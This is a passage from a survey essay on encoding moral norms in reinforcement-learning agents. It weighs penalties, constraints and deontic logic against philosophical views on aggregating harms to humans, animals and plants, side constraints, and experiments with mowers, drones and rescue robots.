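Rosen and colleagues compared four learning methods with an agent that moves at random. Ordinary PPO ignores the moral cost. "Shaped" PPO subtracts 50 times the cost from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) both maximise reward while trying to keep the cost below a limit. PPO-Lagrangian does this by adjusting a penalty as training goes on, and CPO by restricting each change to the policy. Averaged over the six layouts tested with the utilitarian chain, the scores were:

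| Method | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped PPO | 0.88 | 0.79–0.95 |
| CPO | 0.73 | 0.47–0.91 |
| Random moves | 0.23 | 0.05–0.54 |
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.02–0.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |

Two of the trained agents did worse than an agent moving at random, probably because an agent that walks straight to its goal never touches a lever, while a random one sometimes pulls it by chance. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also had a cost limit of zero, which no policy can meet in the classic trolley task because somebody dies whichever way the lever points. The limit can't fully explain PPO-Lagrangian's failure, since CPO had the same limit and did much better.

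The best method was a plain penalty with a suitable weight, as in Pac-Man. But a penalty based on such steep weights gives the agent little reason to protect animals when humans are also present. If the designer scales the penalty between 0 and 1, as the software allows, and multiplies it by 50, the agent loses 49.5 points for harming every human and half a point for harming every animal. Rosen and colleagues do report that shaped PPO and CPO often satisfied the highest norms at the expense of lower ones.

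A different chain ranks the agent's own safety below that of humans and animals but above that of other robots. Under this chain, both methods saved nearly all the humans and animals and let the agent come to harm. However, many of the tasks have only animals as bystanders, and in those the norm about animals almost entirely determines the agent's choice.

### Whether a strict ranking is utilitarian

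Rosen and colleagues justify the order of the chain in two ways. They cite psychological research that found people judge harm to humans as more serious than harm to other beings, care most about animals that seem sentient or close to humans, and usually treat damage to a robot as a loss to its owner. These are findings about what people think, and people could be wrong. They also appeal to welfare consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. They write that human welfare is arguably more complex than animal welfare, and animal welfare more complex than robot welfare.

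Complexity may be a reason to give each human a larger weight, but it doesn't support a strict ranking. If a human life contained 1,000 times as much welfare as a sheep's, a utilitarian would save 1,001 sheep before one human. A strict ranking would require that no finite number of sheep has as much welfare as one person. The place of robots in the ranking is also odd, because if they have no experiences, a utilitarian gives them no weight of their own and counts the owner's loss among the harms to humans.

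The chain is therefore utilitarian only within each kind of being, and even there it minimises the number harmed, regardless of how badly each one is hurt.

One can reject the strict ranking and still hold that humans matter more than animals. In *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, Eggel and Martin assume for the sake of argument that humans do matter more, because wildlife managers are unlikely to accept anything else. They still think that always putting basic human interests first, however many animals are affected, devalues animals without justification. Where both face death or serious illness, they think 8 humans should usually take priority over 10 animals, but 1,000 animals might take priority over one human. They stress that these ratios are only illustrations. They use this reasoning to question mass culls meant to stop a disease spreading to people, such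 as the killing of millions of farmed mink in 2020.

### Where the sum goes wrong for humans

Adding up harms is difficult even when all the victims belong to one species. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn their earlier definition into a quantity. If an action causes outcome o rather than o′, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is the victim's utility and d is the default utility. If several alternatives are possible, the largest result counts.

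Measuring harm against the best available action can give a different result from measuring it against a default action. In the example of the two treatments with equal survival rates, Richens and colleagues found that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues get 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients dead, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, so by this measure choosing treatment 1 harmed those patients. Richens and colleagues call the measure "max harm" and object that it forces a comparison with the best available action for every patient. A doctor may only want to know how many patients died who would have lived without treatment.

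Risk is another difficulty. Beckers and colleagues think that the natural approach of multiplying each harm by its probability sometimes gives unreasonable results. Their example is a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. The passenger's utility is 1 for a quick journey, 0.9 for a slower one and −1,000,000 for death. With a default of 1, and leaving out crashes that would happen at either speed, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. The lower speed is better by this measure, but in the example most people prefer the higher one, even after hearing the figures.

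Beckers and colleagues therefore apply a weighting function to the probabilities before adding up the harms. If the function treats one in two million as zero, the faster car's expected harm is zero, while the slower car's is still 0.1. This reproduces the preference for the faster car but doesn't show that the preference is reasonable. They themselves mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that more people died as a result.

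Rounding small risks to zero is especially dangerous for animals that live in large numbers. If a fleet of mowers exposes each of ten million frogs to a one in two million risk of death, about five frogs will die, but the weighted harm is zero.

A sum also ignores how harm is distributed. Drawing on work by Heidari and colleagues, Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of harm. The expected harm is 1 in both cases, but people find it more troubling to single out a victim. A function that shrinks small probabilities would fit this reaction, whereas the one Heidari and colleagues use inflates them and would make the shared risk look worse.

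In the most drastic case, a healthy man called Billy walks past a hospital where five patients need organs. Killing him would save all five, so maximising utility seems to require it. Beckers and colleagues set each person's default to their current state of health, so taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But the patients' current condition will soon kill them. If the default is instead to be alive next year, leaving Billy alone harms five people and killing him harms one, so the sum again favours killing him. Whether Billy is protected depends on which default the designer chooses.

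They also suggest adding a fixed penalty α when the average harm to some group exceeds the average for the whole population by a set amount. The designer lists the groups in advance, and a group can be a single individual, so the penalty could also protect Billy. It could apply to the frogs in one pond too, but people usually object to drowning all of them because it would wipe out a colony, which has little to do with whether harm is spread fairly among frogs.

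### One hiker and a million geese

A rescue drone has to bring medicine to a hiker who will otherwise die. The only route crosses an estuary full of resting geese. The drone will startle them all, but they will settle within ten minutes. Suppose each goose's fright is a millionth as bad as the hiker's death. Simply adding up the harms implies that the drone should fly if there are fewer than a million geese and stay on the ground if there are more.

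Most people would send the drone anyway. A fixed penalty, α, for disproportionate harm to one individual doesn't fully explain why. Even if α is as large as 1,000 deaths, it justifies sending the drone when a million geese would be frightened, but not when just over 1,001 million would be, because the frights then outweigh the hiker's death plus the penalty.

Nevertheless, there is a good case for summing. If each goose's welfare has the same value, the millionth fright is as bad as the first, and a million frights are a million times as bad as one. Anyone who denies this must explain why frightening another goose sometimes adds nothing. There is also an argument from small steps. Some number of people losing both legs seems worse than one death, some larger number losing one leg seems worse than that, and so on down to a brief fright. Each step is plausible, and together they imply that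 enough frights outweigh a death.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that people already accept such trades. If five million people with headaches each drove to buy medicine, at a one in a million risk of dying on the way, about five would die, yet hardly anyone thinks they should all stay at home. He uses this case to show that common judgments form a cycle. One death seems worse than five million headaches, the headaches seem worse than the risk of driving, and exposing five million people to the same risk from poisonous gas seems worse than one death.

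Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so their judgments concern different things and don't form a cycle. That may explain the judgments, but about five people die in either case. A better reply might be that each driver mainly risks their own life to cure their own headache, whereas grounding the drone makes one hiker bear the whole loss for the comfort of others.

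Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, rejects adding up harms to different individuals. He writes that "suffering is not additive in this way", because many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. By the same reasoning, the mild fright of a million geese does not add up to one goose's extreme fright. Taurek applies this to deaths too. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, describes Taurek's main case, in which David needs a whole dose of a drug to survive and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and would do the same if there were fifty other people instead of five.

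In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) reconstructs part of Taurek's argument from two premises. The first is that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. The second is that a bystander ought to do whatever that man ought to do, so it cannot be true that the bystander ought to save the life. Parfit asks whether something about the man could give him a permission that the bystander lacks. An obvious candidate is that the arm is his own. If that is right, the argument fails for bystanders, and it certainly fails for a drone, which has no arm of its own at stake.

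Taurek is right that no goose suffers a million frights, but the number can still matter because each additional goose is another animal that suffers. His view is also hard for a designer to accept, since it gives them no reason to program a mower to hit one hedgehog instead of fifty.

T. M. Scanlon has a narrower objection to adding up harms. In an example from *What We Owe to Each Other*, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room. He is getting very painful shocks, and the station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks Jones should not have to wait, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubts, apparently in jest, that this matches common moral convictions.

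Comparing people one at a time makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five lives rather than one, because each of the six has an equally strong complaint. Zhang (2024) reports in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon later said his treatment of aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory" part of the book.

### Counting only relevant harms

Scanlon also suggested that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) develops this into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agent should then satisfy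 the greatest total of relevant claims.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, adds a test of relevance. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, with as much concern for themselves as morality allows, could permissibly put it first. Someone facing paraplegia may spend their own money on avoiding it instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

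In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% said that no number of cases of either condition could outweigh a death, and 4% said that enough cases of either could. Voorhoeve points out that the sample is unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers.

The test needs some adjustment to apply to the estuary, because geese have no moral duties and so nobody can ask what a goose may permissibly prefer. But a person can imagine being in the goose's place while keeping a person's duties, and ten minutes of fright would not justify that person in letting the hiker die. The drone should therefore fly, however many geese there are. Eggel and Martin's version gives the same answer, since it never adds up trivial interests against a death. By the same reasoning, they allow farmers to chase any number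 of playing wild hogs out of crops that the farmers live on.

A designer could write the principle as a filter on the sum. Let H be the largest harm on the other side, and count a harm h only if

h ≥ θH,

where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Now suppose that the drone will kill the geese in its path, and that killing a goose is 2% as bad as letting the hiker die. With θ = 0.01, goose deaths count, and 51 of them outweigh the hiker. With θ = 0.03, no number of them does. A small change in the threshold, or in the estimate for a goose, moves the answer from 51 to infinity.

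Limited aggregation also leads to cycles. Eggel and Martin give the standard example, in which it is better to prevent 1,000 broken legs than one case of paralysis, and better to prevent a million migraines than 1,000 broken legs, but better to prevent the paralysis than the migraines. They endorse David Lefkowitz's solution, which sorts harms into overlapping groups and allows aggregation only within a group. But broken legs then share one group with paralysis and another with migraines, while paralysis and migraines share none. This same pattern produces the cycle, so the groups describe the problem more than they solve it.

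The three judgments form a cycle, so no set of penalties can reproduce them all. A reward function gives each outcome one number, and a ranking by number cannot contain a cycle. The designer could instead program the agent to compare claims directly. But whether a claim is relevant depends on the strongest claim competing with it, so adding a third option could change how the agent ranks the first two. Voorhoeve discusses this objection and rejects it.

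Patrick Tomlin raises further problems of consistency, which Mann tries to answer in *The relevance view*. Mann (2026) still defends the approach, arguing that it makes coherent sense of intuitions that we should sum some harms but not all. That is its main attraction, and those intuitions are also most of the evidence for it. Philosophers have tested them mainly on cases with human victims.

### How much a bee can lose

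Whether a goose's death can be weighed against a hiker's depends on how much a goose has to lose. Researchers use the term "welfare range" for the difference between the best and the worst a being's welfare can be. Bob Fischer and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities have estimated the welfare ranges of animals from pigs and chickens to shrimp and bees, relative to that of humans. They assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and infer how intense these can be from each animal's known behaviour and abilities.

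Philosophers who think that friendship or knowledge also makes a life go well will find this too narrow. The inference is also very uncertain, since no instrument measures how intense a bee's pain is, and an ability such as learning from injury may reveal little about how much the injury hurts.

Welfare can also be compared at a moment or over a lifetime. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, notes that Fischer's estimates concern momentary welfare, whereas his own definition covers a whole lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that a bee's welfare range at any moment is a tenth of a human's, and that the bee lives for six weeks and the human for 80 years. The bee's lifetime range is then only about one seven-thousandth of the human's. The momentary figure is the right one for a robot that might cause a bee an hour of pain, while the lifetime figure is closer to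 right for a robot that might kill the bee.

Lohmar asks whether any number of bees, or other animals with a tiny range of lifetime welfare, could outweigh one human life. Limited aggregation seems to imply that none could. On this view, benefits that are tiny compared with saving a person, such as curing headaches, don't count against saving that person, however many there are. Even the greatest benefit to a bee is that small.

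Lohmar rejects this argument by imagining beings whose welfare range is a million times larger than a human's. If tiny benefits never count, an agent should save one such being rather than a billion people, even though saving the people would do 1,000 times as much good. Someone could answer that human lives pass an absolute threshold of importance and bee lives don't. Lohmar finds that suspiciously convenient, since the imaginary beings would presumably set the threshold above human lives.

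He also argues from fairness. People can nearly always save human lives by giving spare money to charity, so if humans had absolute priority, nobody should ever spend anything on bees. Even the minute it takes to let a trapped bee out of a room might be wasted, since such minutes add up. Finally, he argues from empathy that a bee's life is all the bee has, even if it looks insignificant to a person.

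Lohmar's solution is to count a benefit as relevant if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to what that individual could ever have. Saving a bee's life is a small benefit in absolute terms but a very large one for the bee, so it can be weighed against saving a human life. The absolute measure is also necessary. Suppose curing a human headache does as much good as saving a bee. If only the relative measure counted, the agent would have to save one bee rather than cure everyone on Earth of a headache.

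The combined principle gives the answers Lohmar wants in each pair of cases, but those answers together form another cycle. Enough bees outweigh a human life, enough headaches outweigh those bees, and the human life outweighs any number of headaches. A designer who adopts the principle would face the same difficulty with reward functions as before. Lohmar calls his conclusion very preliminary. He uses imaginary beings to make a strong case against ignoring bees altogether, but he doesn't show how many bees are worth a human life.

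None of these methods gives a figure for plants. Eggel and Martin leave plants out because they assume plants are not aware of what happens to them, and a range of pleasure and pain can't be measured in an oak that feels neither. Someone who thinks an oak has a good of its own can say that drought is bad for it, but would still need a unit for comparing that harm with a cow's thirst.

Giving each plant a small, invented weight is a risky compromise because plants are so numerous. If a grass plant counted for a millionth of a hedgehog, ploughing up a meadow with two million of them would be as bad as killing two hedgehogs. If plants had a weight of zero, felling an oak would add nothing to the total harm unless it also harmed an animal or a person. To protect the oak for its own sake, the designer would have to write a separate norm and decide how much the tractor should give up to obey it,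 which can't be worked out from the sum.

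## Whether the fewest violations is what the norm asks for

A designer who gives the oak its own norm, F(fell(x) | oak(x)), can still read it either as a ban on the tractor felling any oak or as a goal of felling as few oaks as possible. The two readings agree whenever the tractor can leave every oak standing, but disagree when felling one oak today is the only way to avoid felling two next week.

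### The theorem about violation counts

In their 2025 version of the restraining bolt, Neufeld and colleagues adopt the second reading and prove a theorem about it. They treat each norm as a separate objective. Let v_t be 1 if the agent violates the norm at step t, and 0 if it doesn't. For that norm, the value of a policy π starting from state s is

V(π, s) = −E[v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …],

where E stands for the expected value and γ is the discount factor. A policy is *maximally compliant* if no other policy has a higher value for any norm in any state. The theorem states that a maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of every norm.

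The proof is short. The sum in the brackets is the discounted count of violations and V is its negative, so a policy that maximizes V minimizes the count. This confirms that the penalties do what Neufeld and colleagues intended, but it can't show that counting violations is the right way to read a prohibition, because their definition of compliance already assumes that it is.

A maximally compliant policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms at once. If a merchant can reach the market before sundown only by crossing a dangerous area, he has no such action, so his norms need an order of priority. With a single norm the condition always holds, because some action must be best for it. The condition therefore rules out only conflicts between different norms, although a single norm can also conflict with itself.

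### One hedgehog now or two later

Suppose a mower is rolling down a slope. It can turn now and hit one hedgehog, or carry straight on and hit two at the bottom, where it will have no room to avoid them. If the bottom is three steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the two later hits count as 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so the maximally compliant mower turns. If the bottom is ten steps away, they count as only 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so it carries on. It does so whenever the bottom is seven or more steps away.

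Discounting makes a hedgehog's death count for less if it happens ten steps later, which seems hard to justify. It also gives the agent a reason to postpone any violation it can't avoid. In runs of limited length, the designer can remove both effects by setting γ to 1. The mower then turns no matter how far away the bottom is, which leaves open whether it should.

The labels determine whose violations are counted. The merchant's formula ♢(at_tree ∧ extract) covers only his own logging, so he has no reason to stop a bandit from felling two trees. If the designer instead used the label "tree_falls", which is true whoever fells the tree, the merchant would have a reason to fell one tree across the path to keep the bandit away from two others.

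### Constraints and a "utilitarianism of rights"

The philosopher Robert Nozick supplied the standard terms for rejecting this kind of trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he used them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to defend a state that does little more than protect rights. A "utilitarianism of rights" aims to minimize the total number of violations, so it permits one violation that prevents several others. A *side constraint* limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimizing violations.

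A standard example is a sheriff who could prevent killings by others if he killed an innocent person. A utilitarian about rights would tell him to do it. A side constraint forbids it, and does not by itself oblige him to prevent what others do. The lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) extend this to a person's own future acts. On that view, nobody may break a constraint now, even if they will otherwise break it many times later, so the mower must not turn.

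This is a less convincing case than the sheriff's, because the mower will hit somebody whatever it does. In the original trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967, the driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. Foot thought he should steer towards the one, since he kills people on either track. An example from Frances Kamm supports the opposite answer. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and he can now save them only by killing a bystander and putting the body over the bomb. This would reduce his own killings from five to one, but Kamm thinks he must not do it.

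The driver's victim dies as a side effect of steering, whereas the man with the bomb uses his victim as a tool. The mower on the slope is more like the driver. But ♢hit_hedgehog would also be true of a mower that deliberately wedged a hedgehog under its wheels to stop itself, so a count based on that formula does not distinguish the two mowers.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked what could justify constraints at all. If violations are bad enough to forbid, five seem worse than one, so it looks irrational to forbid a violation that would prevent five others just like it. Scheffler accepted a *prerogative* that lets people give their own lives and projects extra weight instead of always producing the best outcome, but he found no satisfactory rationale for *restrictions*, his term for constraints.

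Nozick defends the constraint on the ground that people are separate. Each has only one life, and when one person is harmed for another's benefit, there is no larger being that benefits overall. But the five other victims are separate people too, so this doesn't explain why the agent should let them die. Kamm argues that a constraint gives everyone a higher status. If nobody may kill one person even to prevent five killings, then everyone is more inviolable, including the five. Shelly Kagan answered that permitting the killing would also give everyone a kind of status, a stronger claim to be saved.

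Eric Mack's *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) tries to derive the restriction from the prerogative. If a person may decline to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, others may not suppress her exercise of that prerogative to bring about that outcome. This argument is promising for people, but it is harder to apply to an animal such as a hedgehog because it relies on the ability to decline.

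Another defence is that a prohibition has nothing to do with amounts. Neumann (2020), in *Side Constraint Morality*, observes that biblical commands are mostly to do or not do certain kinds of thing, rather than to maximise or minimise anything. Someone who obeys "do not steal" need not be trying to reduce the amount of stealing, so Scheffler can't accuse them of pursuing that goal badly. But the wording alone doesn't settle the matter, because lawmakers also phrase speed limits as plain prohibitions, and the purpose of speed limits is to reduce accidents.

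Treating a norm as a personal goal can also be self-defeating when several agents do it, a problem Derek Parfit pointed out for moral theories in general. Suppose that two mowers are each about to hit three hedgehogs. Each can either brake, which spares one of its own victims, or send a signal that spares two of the other's. If each minimises its own count, both brake and each hits two, whereas each would have hit only one if both had sent the signal. A constraint that isn't a goal can't be self-defeating in this way, but if the mowers brake, four hedgehogs still die instead of two.

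Constraints don't have to be absolute. Richard Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for moving from "to some extent" to "entirely", since reasons for giving rights some weight against totals don't show that rights always outweigh them. A designer could write a constraint that gives way when one violation would prevent, say, a hundred, though someone would have to choose the number.

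Scheffler's challenge is particularly strong for machines, because the designer of a mower chooses a policy for thousands of machines in advance, while the sheriff has to decide what he himself will do to the person in front of him. If hedgehogs are equally likely to be anywhere on the slope, a policy of turning gives each of them a better chance of survival, and it is hard to say what a hedgehog gains from an inviolability that makes it more likely to die.

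### "Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people"

Perhaps constraints protect only people. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book, examines a position that he labels "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It has two clauses:

- Maximise the total happiness of all living beings.
- Place strict side constraints on what anyone may do to human beings.

He intends the first clause only as a limit. It forbids sacrificing an animal unless the benefit to others is greater than the animal's loss, but it doesn't require anyone to produce the greatest possible total. A farm robot's designer could write the first clause as a penalty equal to the animal's loss, and the second as a ban that no reward can override.

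Nozick calls the position "too minimal". He objects that it forbids causing a person slight discomfort even to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. He also imagines that people are "utility devourers", who always gain much more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses. The first clause would then permit almost every sacrifice. A farm robot would likewise accept almost every sacrifice of an animal if its designer scored the farmer's convenience highly enough.

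The position also seems to allow painless killing, since it counts only happiness and suffering. Nozick asks whether someone could kill a person if they immediately created another who would be just as happy, leaving the total unchanged. He concludes that utilitarianism "won't do as the whole story" even for animals, but he doesn't work out what should replace it.

Regan compares an animal, as the utilitarian sees it, to a cup that can hold sweet or bitter liquid. On this view the liquid has value but the cup has none, so breaking the cup doesn't matter if the same amount of liquid goes into a new one. Regan holds that the animal has inherent value, so for him the cup itself has value too.

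Counting violations avoids part of Regan's objection. If a robot kills a hen and hatches an equally happy chick, the count still rises by one, whereas total happiness stays the same. But hens are still interchangeable in the count, and the agent may kill one to avoid killing two.

Nozick was not persuaded by Regan's alternative. In a 1983 review, the subject of *Nozick's libertarian critique of Regan* (Milburn, 2018), he suggested that members of any species may give one another extra weight. A robot belongs to no species, so it could not use this defence on its own behalf, although its owner could.

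### Degrees of badness

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, draw on a philosophical distinction that explains why a penalty differs from a prohibition. *Right* and *wrong* are deontic categories, like "forbidden" and "obligatory", while *good* and *bad* are evaluative. On the standard view they present, an action is either right or wrong, with no degrees and nothing in between. Good and bad come in degrees, allow a neutral middle, and depend on the alternatives.

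A reward also comes in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that nobody can interpret a reward signal as right or wrong, only as an amount of goodness or badness, or perhaps as a reason for or against an action. A penalty therefore seems to turn a wrong act into a merely bad one. The norm makes eating a ghost wrong, but a penalty of 1,637 points makes it bad only by that amount, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

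Even as a measure of badness, one total for each action can't show that there were two different considerations. In one of their examples, a person can either keep a promise to have dinner with a friend or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still explains why the person should apologise to the friend.

In their scheme, actions and policies, unlike rewards, can be right or wrong. A designer first needs a reward function that represents morality alone. The morally right policy is the one that maximises this reward, and an action is right if it belongs to that policy.

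By this standard, they find no basis for calling the first vegan Pac-Man's behaviour moral. Noothigattu and colleagues trained its constrained policy on an inferred reward function with these weights, before rescaling:

| Event | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | +0.003 |
| Clearing the maze | +0.551 |
| Eating a scared ghost | −0.971 |
| Colliding with a normal ghost | −0.234 |

Only the third weight, the one for eating scared ghosts, relates to the norm. The others concern success in the game, so Knoks and Slavkovik are right that the policy mixes morality with self-interest. But a designer could easily separate the two by deleting the other weights, which would leave a moral reward function.

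They prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks them. But they object that a fixed ranking makes one value more important than another in every situation, even though a promise may outweigh someone's welfare in some cases and not in others. They also object to counting the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and letting it rank above other values. Neufeld and colleagues avoid the second problem because they rank ordinary reward last.

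The scheme doesn't imply Nozick's view, though. If the moral reward is −1 for every hedgehog hit and γ is 1, the optimal policy is to turn on the slope, so turning counts as right. To represent a side constraint, the designer could set γ to 0 for the norm. Only a violation at the present step would then count, so the mower would carry straight on, because that harms nobody yet.

With γ at 0, however, the agent looks only one move ahead, so it can enter a corridor where every available move does harm. A second objective could correct this. The agent would first avoid violating the norm now, then choose among the remaining actions the one with the fewest expected violations later, and only then consider its reward. It would stay out of the corridor if it could do so without violating the norm, but would never commit a violation to stay out.

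### The best policy among those that comply

Another approach assigns no number to the norm. The designer states a condition, discards every policy that fails it, and picks the policy with the highest reward from the rest. Researchers at Oregon State University developed this approach from a logic by the philosopher John Horty, whose *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) derives obligations from the value of outcomes.

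Horty pictures time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment of choice, and each complete path through the tree is a history with a value. An action rules out some histories and leaves others open. An agent *sees to it that* A if A is true in every history that its action leaves open. It *ought* to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. In Horty's version, one action is better than another if it does at least as well whatever else happens, and sometimes does better.

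Actions in an MDP have probabilistic outcomes, so *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a variant called Expected Act Utilitarianism, which ranks actions by their expected value. In a worked example, the agent can take an action worth 7.5, or one worth 7.0 that leads to a further choice. The first action is optimal, so the agent ought to bring about whatever is true in all the histories that begin with that action. The paper also adds a strategic "ought", which covers what the agent would guarantee by acting optimally both now and afterwards.

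These definitions make obligation depend entirely on value, so a mower that earns points only for cutting grass ought to drive over the hedgehog. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) therefore distinguish the explicit reward for the agent's mission from an implicit moral reward that would make compliance optimal. They never write down the moral reward, and they note a circularity in it. Deciding which histories deserve a high moral value requires a criterion, and the obvious one is the norm that the value was supposed to explain. In practice, their method uses only the logical condition.

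Shea-Blymyer and Abbas test the approach on a drone that has to carry biohazardous material to a hospital without flying over a playground. Wind makes each move fail 30% of the time, so no policy can be completely safe, and the obligation has to allow for some failures:

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬♢playground)].

The norm is that the agent α ought to follow a strategy that avoids the playground with a probability of at least 75%. A program finds the policy with the most reward and checks it against this condition. The policy fails because the drone's short route crosses the playground nearly every time. The program then adjusts the policy in small steps. While the probability of avoiding the playground is below 75%, each step raises it. Once it reaches 75%, each step increases the reward instead.

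The original policy had an expected reward of 142. The adjusted one earned nearly 120 and avoided the playground about 75% of the time. Another method, which pursued safety and reward together at every step, avoided it almost always and earned slightly less than 110. The adjusted policy therefore earns about ten more points than this method, but its drone crosses the playground on about a quarter of its flights. The condition allows a certain share of violations, and the agent has an incentive to use all of it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose 75% only for the experiment and say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis.

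A probability threshold also does not account for how many violations occur in a run. Suppose one policy is certain to hit one hedgehog, and another has a 20% chance of hitting ten. The second hits two on average, but it has an 80% chance of hitting none, so it satisfies a 75% threshold for avoiding any violation, which the first fails. A designer who wants to limit the number of victims would need a different condition.

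Makarova and Abbas start with a policy that satisfies the condition and improve it one state at a time. In each state, they keep only the actions that leave a high enough probability of compliance, then choose the most rewarding one. They prove that without random exploration, this process ends after finitely many steps in a policy that still complies and is a local optimum, meaning that no change of action in a single state could increase the reward without breaking the condition.

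The algorithm may still stop well short of the best compliant policy. In a test with six states, it stopped at a value of 26, when the best compliant policy had a value of 79. Random exploration can help it move past such points. In a harder task, where the agent needed at least an 85% probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the best setting found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs.

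This is a fairly good way to fail for a norm about harm, because the agent keeps to the norm even though it does its job badly. If a penalty is too small, the agent does its job well but breaks the norm. However, both Oregon methods require the environment's probabilities to be known, and the algorithm also needs a compliant policy to start from.

### Rescue robots that leave their task

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare agents that count benefits with agents that follow a rule. A rescue vehicle crosses a grid of 20 by 20 cells containing five victims and five hazard zones. Its user assigns it one victim. Each victim has a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two at once. Entering a hazard cell violates the norm. The five types of agent differ in what can make them depart from the assigned task:

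- **Amoral:** nothing.
- **Utilitarian:** the chance to pick up another victim nearby, if this raises a score based on rescues, deaths, hazards and time.
- **Deontic:** a hazard on the way, if another move avoids it.
- **Utilitarian-deontic:** another victim, if the pickup raises the score and respects the norm.
- **Dutiful:** the same, but only if the assigned victim can still be saved.

Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. Entering a hazard cell took five extra time units in one condition and no extra time in the other.

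| Agent | Assigned victim saved, slow hazards | Assigned victim saved, no extra cost | Violations, slow hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | Some |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% | Most |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | None |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low | 50.7% | None |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | None |

With slow hazards, the dutiful agent also rescued the most victims in total, followed by the utilitarian-deontic one. Without the extra cost, they rescued an average of 1.54 and 1.36 victims per run.

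The utilitarian agent's poor results are weak evidence against maximising, because the agent compares the present with the moment after the next pickup and doesn't check whether the detour will make it miss the assigned victim's deadline. The dutiful agent does check, and saves more people. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would also have a reason to make this check.

The rule's drawback is clearer in the second condition, where hazards had no effect on speed. The amoral agent saved every assigned victim, while the deontic agent failed to save almost a fifth of them. These losses seem unacceptable if the norm only protects the vehicle, but they may be acceptable if it prevents the vehicle from crushing other survivors.

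### When every action harms something

An agent that can stand still rarely has to break a prohibition. A tractor, for example, can avoid felling oaks by staying parked. But if the agent is already moving, or also has a duty to act, every option may involve a violation. In that case the deontic rescue agent carries on with its task, because it changes course only if another move leads to a better state under the norm. It had no violations in any run, so the experiment provides little evidence about such cases.

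The constrained methods also work poorly when a violation is unavoidable or has already happened. If no policy satisfies the condition, they have none to choose from. The algorithm by Makarova and Abbas allows every action in a state from which the agent can no longer comply. If the condition is to hit no hedgehogs, then once a mower has hit one, the algorithm no longer prevents it from hitting the next. A restraining bolt handles this better because it resets after each violation. Makarova and Abbas say that they do not yet address conflicts between norms.

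Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, keep the constraint but count only the harm beyond the unavoidable minimum. If a car's four possible actions are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, they subtract 5 from each number and assign costs of 0, 4, 0 and 2. An agent with a limit of 0 may take the first or third action, and one with a limit of 2 may also take the fourth. At least one action always has a cost of 0, so the agent always has a permitted action. Absolutely forbidden actions get an infinite cost, so the model can't represent a situation in which every action is absolutely forbidden.

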